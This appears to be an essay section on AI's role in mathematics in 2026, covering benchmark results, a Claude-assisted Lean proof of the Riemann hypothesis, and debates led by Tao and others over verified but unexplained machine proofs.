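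For most of these results, people posed the problem and wrote a prompt but did not guide the argument. Tao had objected to this push-button autonomy in February. The results also have breadth on the scale he had hoped for, except that the problems were not shallow.

In the August essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao warned that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. A list of solved problems cannot by itself give a success rate. First Proof's third batch, released on 14 October, helps fill this gap. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), it used ten new problems with unpublished solutions of up to twelve pages, and again allowed 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil, the harness led from ETH Zurich, passed nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven. Three other systems passed four, three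 and none.

The problems and the scoring had changed since June, so comparing the two batches doesn't show how fast AI improved. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that the new scale ran from −1 to 1 and that one system, Siege, received a zero for each of the five problems for which it declined to submit an answer. Still, nine out of ten is far above the 1% or 2% that Tao had cited in March. Part of the gap comes from the choice of problems, since somebody had already solved each First Proof problem in a few pages, while nobody knew whether the remaining Erdős problems had short solutions.

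### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is roughly the claim that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and so the clearest example of what Tao had thought it naive to give to an AI. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The Lean community certified it the next day.

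Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who contributed what. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about function fields, a setting in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a function that is zero many times over at each of the points one wants to count. A function can have only so many zeros, so this limits the number of points. Checking that the function is zero many times over at a point requires differentiating it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

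Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would stand in for one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested making the chain √X lifts long for a sum over the numbers up to X, which is a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge presents this as one of tens of such moments, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

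The proof also drew on work by another AI. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result from OpenAI's October release and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November. This account comes from one participant, who wrote it in a hurry and works for the company that makes Claude. But he claims less for the machine than he might have, since he credits himself with the starting point and the direction.

Other mathematicians can't easily tell how much Alpöge himself mattered. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theorist's blog, says that he has been perhaps better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. The post doesn't settle how much of this is due to his skill and how much to his access to better models and more computing power, but supposes that both contributed. Giving other number theorists the same model could answer the question, but Alpöge used an internal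 one.

In March Tao had told Patel that fully autonomous, one-shot approaches were wrong for problems like this, and that he could imagine "smart humans assisted by extremely powerful AI tools" solving one. That describes Alpöge's work with Claude fairly well. Tao's guess about the date was much less accurate. Williams reports that he had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters on the website Metaculus also did badly. A week before the announcement, they expected a proof in about 2035.

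### Who works in the factory now

In Tao's 2024 plan, people made the parts and chatbots translated them into Lean. By 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by themselves) were writing the Lean proofs for the algebra catalogue that Araújo, Hůla and colleagues describe. For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude did much of the work of making the parts and of translating them into Lean.

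Alpöge writes that he and Claude found the argument and formalised it. Williams says the 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, Torres notes, so Alpöge released only the code.

Lean still does the checking, but for a slightly different reason. Tao wanted it to replace trust between strangers, whereas Alpöge needed it because nobody could read everything Claude had written. There is still a project manager, but the crowd of volunteers is now optional.

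Tao was right that AI would make it possible to work on hundreds of problems at once, and for about a year and a half he was also right that the hardest problems were a poor use of AI. He based that second judgement on models that missed the clever steps, and it no longer held by September 2026 because newer models could find them. His claim that people supply the ideas has failed as a general rule, since most of the October results needed only a prompt and Claude supplied important steps in the Riemann proof. The claim holds better for the choice of problem and the initial strategy, which people provided for the Riemann hypothesis and the unforced Navier–Stokes equations. By the autumn, therefore, Sahai's description of the present fit the evidence better than Tao's. Tsimerman's prediction about conjectures and definitions is still open, because people chose the question in all of these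 cases.

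## Whether checked proofs are enough without human understanding

In 2024 Tao thought that mathematicians' need to trust one another kept their collaborations small. He explains in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI* that other sciences tolerate small errors better, because one slightly wrong data point rarely ruins an experiment. Lean removes the need for that trust, and by 2026 Tao was more worried about what happens to a proof after Lean has accepted it.

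Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that mathematicians seldom check every line of a long paper. They rely partly on its "smell", an early impression of the argument's quality. If a proof has a clear strategy for its main difficulties, readers expect to be able to fix small errors such as a misplaced sign. This habit works badly with AI-written proofs, because language models write text that looks like a good proof whether or not it is one.

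Formalisation helps mathematicians check that a proof is correct, and it was getting easier. Klowden and Tao estimate that it takes five to ten times as much effort as writing an ordinary proof, down from Tao's 2024 estimate of 20 times. But mathematicians also want to know which steps are new, which are routine, and whether the method might work elsewhere, and they can't learn any of this just from the fact that the code compiles.

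### Five stages from problem to textbook

Tao developed the point in his August 2026 essay, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He asks readers to suppose that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level work at a reasonable cost, and then asks what mathematicians want from research.

Mathematicians want to solve open problems, but they also want to build theories, understand the world, train students and create work of lasting beauty. Historically, these goals advanced together. Solving a hard problem usually required a new technique, which other researchers adopted and taught to their students. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a rough measure of progress toward the other goals.

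Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Exam marks, for example, are a worse guide to learning when teachers teach only what will be in the exam. Tao gives two reasons why AI is likely to have this effect on mathematics. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what people meant to measure. AI companies also have a financial incentive to pursue achievements they can announce, and solved problems are easier to announce than better-trained students.

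To work out what problem solving should achieve, Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and repairs it each time it fails. People could meet the original goal with false proofs, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may be unreadable, and even a readable one is of little use if nobody takes it up. He ends with five stages:

1. **Generation:** a person or a machine finds a proof.
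2. **Verification:** referees or a proof assistant confirm that it is correct.
3. **Exposition:** somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. **Acceptance:** referees and editors publish it, and other mathematicians absorb it into their own work.
5. **Canonicalisation:** the result becomes part of the standard theory, "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao calls the last three stages "proof digestion". AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages, but the later ones still depend on experts' time, so he expects proofs to pile up. Some will wait for a readable account, others for a referee, and published results will be too numerous for anyone to work into textbooks. He calls this "proof indigestion". Sending each of the roughly 700 papers in OpenAI's October release to two referees would require about 1,400 reports, and most refereeing is unpaid.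 By August, the Erdős problems website held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. Some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

AI could also write the explanations. It still tends to dwell on trivial steps, as it did in First Proof, but Tao expects it to improve. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which help the reader see where to slow down. The essay reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, covered in the young Tao's frustrated notes. Tao says he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. But Tao went on to win a Fields Medal, and other readers may have given up on Bourgain.

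Canonicalisation is the slowest stage, and Tao considers it the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after it, and AI learned mathematics from the standard theories that people built this way.

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk about it. He adds that a proof "no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete", even if a proof assistant has verified it. He means that the work is unfinished, not that the theorem might be false. In June 2024 he imagined people extracting insight from ugly machine proofs as a later step, but he now counts this as part of solving the problem.

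### Explaining the Riemann proof

Three months after the essay, Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a paper, saying it would be inappropriate to post over 250,000 pages of "slop". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later Alpöge called the figure a joke. He had deliberately made the text as long as possible, and its real length was about 60,000 pages, which is still too long for any referee to read.

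McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". By Tao's rule, the proof was incomplete when it came out. Alpöge more or less agreed, admitting that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude had used. He promised to understand the argument, speak about it and write it up properly.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, soon rewrote the code in about 300,000 lines, less than 2% of its original length, and added a reading guide. The new version is still more than 70 times as long as the hardest refutation in the Equational Theories Project. Shorter code is easier to study, but readers still need someone to point out the main ideas.

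Several people tried that within days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex in writing a 265-page exposition, followed by a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account, which states exactly which steps readers must still take on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the proof with links to the Lean code. The company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems.

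McBurnett sees this as a hopeful sign that AI can help people understand proofs as well as discover them. It does show that the argument is not hopelessly obscure. But AI systems did much of the writing, and the real test is whether a mathematician can now explain the proof without them. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that mathematicians were still trying to make sense of it on 4 December. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay the million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize's rules came from "a pre-AI era".

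Alessandro Masullo's rival proof had the opposite problem, because mathematicians could read it but it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had worked on the hypothesis for over a decade and had written his 940 pages without AI. Alpöge's announcement pushed him into releasing them early. About ninety people and their coding agents then formalised the argument in Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole proof rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

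### Arguments over unexplained proofs

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede had already drawn the distinction that separates these cases in their September essay on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. They distinguish logical proofs, whose validity a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which contain ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use. In the past, nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without understanding some of the ideas behind it. They say AI can now give us an answer without a solution, like the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* whose answer to life, the universe and everything is 42.

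They call OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes a "genuine and important contribution" because it makes the result certain. They also accept that an inspiring argument with gaps can hold a field back. But they think a real solution has to be both correct and intelligible.

After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede wrote in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should let people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle go through the argument themselves. Nobody can do that with a proof of 17 million lines. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check, which is better evidence than an expert's assurance, but they would be trusting a program and would learn only that the theorem is true.

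Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, makes a more practical objection in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, and that mathematicians can't just hand over true answers without explanations, because people who lack the understanding can't work out what they need to ask. "Technical debt" is software engineers' term for shortcuts that make extra work for somebody later.

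The Riemann hypothesis is a hard case for Cohn's view. Number theorists have spent decades proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always works if the generalised hypothesis is true. Others later found fast tests that don't need the hypothesis, but many theorems still depended on it. A checked proof of the hypothesis would remove the "if" at once, even if nobody understood the proof. But mathematicians could prove those theorems only because they had understood the question so well. A checked answer to a question nobody had thought about would probably be much less useful.

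Other mathematicians also value the checked results before anyone has explained them. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Goldberg (2026) writes that "mathematical truth simply exists", so AI cannot threaten it, but sees a threat to the human infrastructure for understanding that truth. Goldberg expected OpenAI's results to be correct, but left open whether the manuscripts contained any readable proofs that would give people intuition.

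A week after the Riemann announcement, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, called it perhaps the most momentous event in modern mathematics. He compared it to Move 37, a move by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that baffled experts at first. The comparison supports both sides, because the move was good before anyone understood it, but Go players learned from it only by studying it.

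In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), Jeremy Avigad agrees that AI has separated solving problems from understanding mathematics, but he is much less gloomy about it. Mathematicians still decide which questions interest them and which answers they like best. He gives the example of a lecture in which Bernhard Riemann introduced a new way to think about geometry. When it was published in 1868, the young Felix Klein found much of it "dark and difficult to understand", but it is now standard material. By analogy, today's obscure proofs may become clear in time. But Riemann's lecture consisted almost entirely of ideas, whereas readers of a long machine proof have to find the ideas first.

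Tao joined 24 other Fields medallists in a more alarmed statement on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), the declaration he published on his blog, says that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". The signatories complain that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. They fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. They also argue that an idea from an AI won't become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop it.

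Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, shares some of these complaints but draws a different conclusion. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) finds "some tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers. He also calls the papers "atrociously written", says they violate mathematicians' expectations about attribution, and notes that some are wrong. But mathematicians have little control over trillion-dollar companies, so he would rather the profession changed how it hires, publishes and trains students.

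Calegari also rejects the idea that the results have left the subject with little substance. He holds that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a large set of connected conjectures in his own field, would no more "solve number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. To him, famous problems only mark the current limits of understanding. One of his examples is Roger Apéry's proof that the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, is irrational, meaning that it cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. The proof has inspired Calegari for over 30 years because it hints at a deeper theory that nobody has yet found, which a bare certificate of irrationality would not have done.

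Calegari's warning comes from the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, though one case took another two decades. Much of the interest in the field then faded, even though good questions remained. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a revised proof. Calegari wants more work of this kind, and wants departments to reward it in hiring. The example also shows that mathematicians could leave a proof only partly understood long before they had AI.

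### What Tao wants mathematicians to do

Tao's proposals also focus on what mathematicians can change. He calls the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics an "excellent starting point". The declaration came out of a 2025 workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands, and appeared in June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Its 23 recommendations are for individual mathematicians, mathematical organisations, non-profit funders and policymakers.

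In his essay, Tao highlights four of the declaration's recommendations to individuals. Mathematicians should disclose the AI and other software they use, and make their papers easier to review, for instance by supplying formal proofs where feasible. They should give credit and responsibility to people, never to machines. Because AI is bad at attributing ideas, they should also try to find the sources that a result depends on. Tao discloses that he used AI for the essay's literature search and diagrams, to autocomplete text, and to turn his lecture slides into a paper. He does not list AI companies among the declaration's audience, and De Toffoli and Duede report a widespread view that the companies have not followed its principles.

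Tao also wants mathematicians to give less prestige to whoever solves a problem first, and more to the people who explain, referee and organise results. Journals could use AI to filter out submissions with missing citations or incoherent explanations, but he believes they still need human referees. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes more specifically that universities credit a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have credited a new proof. But departments can count theorems more easily than they can judge explanations. If they find a simple way to score explanations, Goodhart's law will apply to that score too.

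More credit alone would not give mathematicians more time. Sahai expects every mathematician to learn how it feels to be unable to keep up, as many able undergraduates already have. The title of his post, *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, fairly summarizes what the backlog would require.

Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's mass release. He had planned to call it "Machine Assisted Proof", but recent events led him to change the talk significantly, as he explains in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026). "Math 1.0" is the traditional system, whose institutions and incentives assume that proofs are scarce. In "Math 2.0", mathematicians would use AI to sustain their community and to preserve the role of understanding in applying mathematics to the real world. Tao warned in the slides that further blind optimisation of problem solving alone is now "actively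 harmful".

### What an industrial era gains and loses

Tao returned to his factory comparison that month in "No More Heroes", an interview for the YouTube channel Numberphile. McBurnett quotes him as saying that mathematics is entering "an industrial era" and will become much larger in scale. Tao found something romantic in the older "heroic age", when Andrew Wiles could work on Fermat's Last Theorem in an attic for seven years. "We are entering an era where exciting new things are possible," he said, "but some things are being lost".

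At Harvard on 16 November, four days before the Riemann announcement, Tao called the future "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. He repeated his hope of testing one method on a thousand problems at once, joking that at present "you need a thousand grad students for that". He also hoped AI could summarise existing arguments and generate large sets of data. He had much the same hopes in 2024.

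People who solved problems themselves usually gained some understanding along the way, but Tao said that AI's way of solving them "does not produce human understanding". In October he told Green, in *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, that he worried about answers arriving "without any understanding of where the answers come from". He advised students at Harvard to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose, and he still does the mathematics himself.
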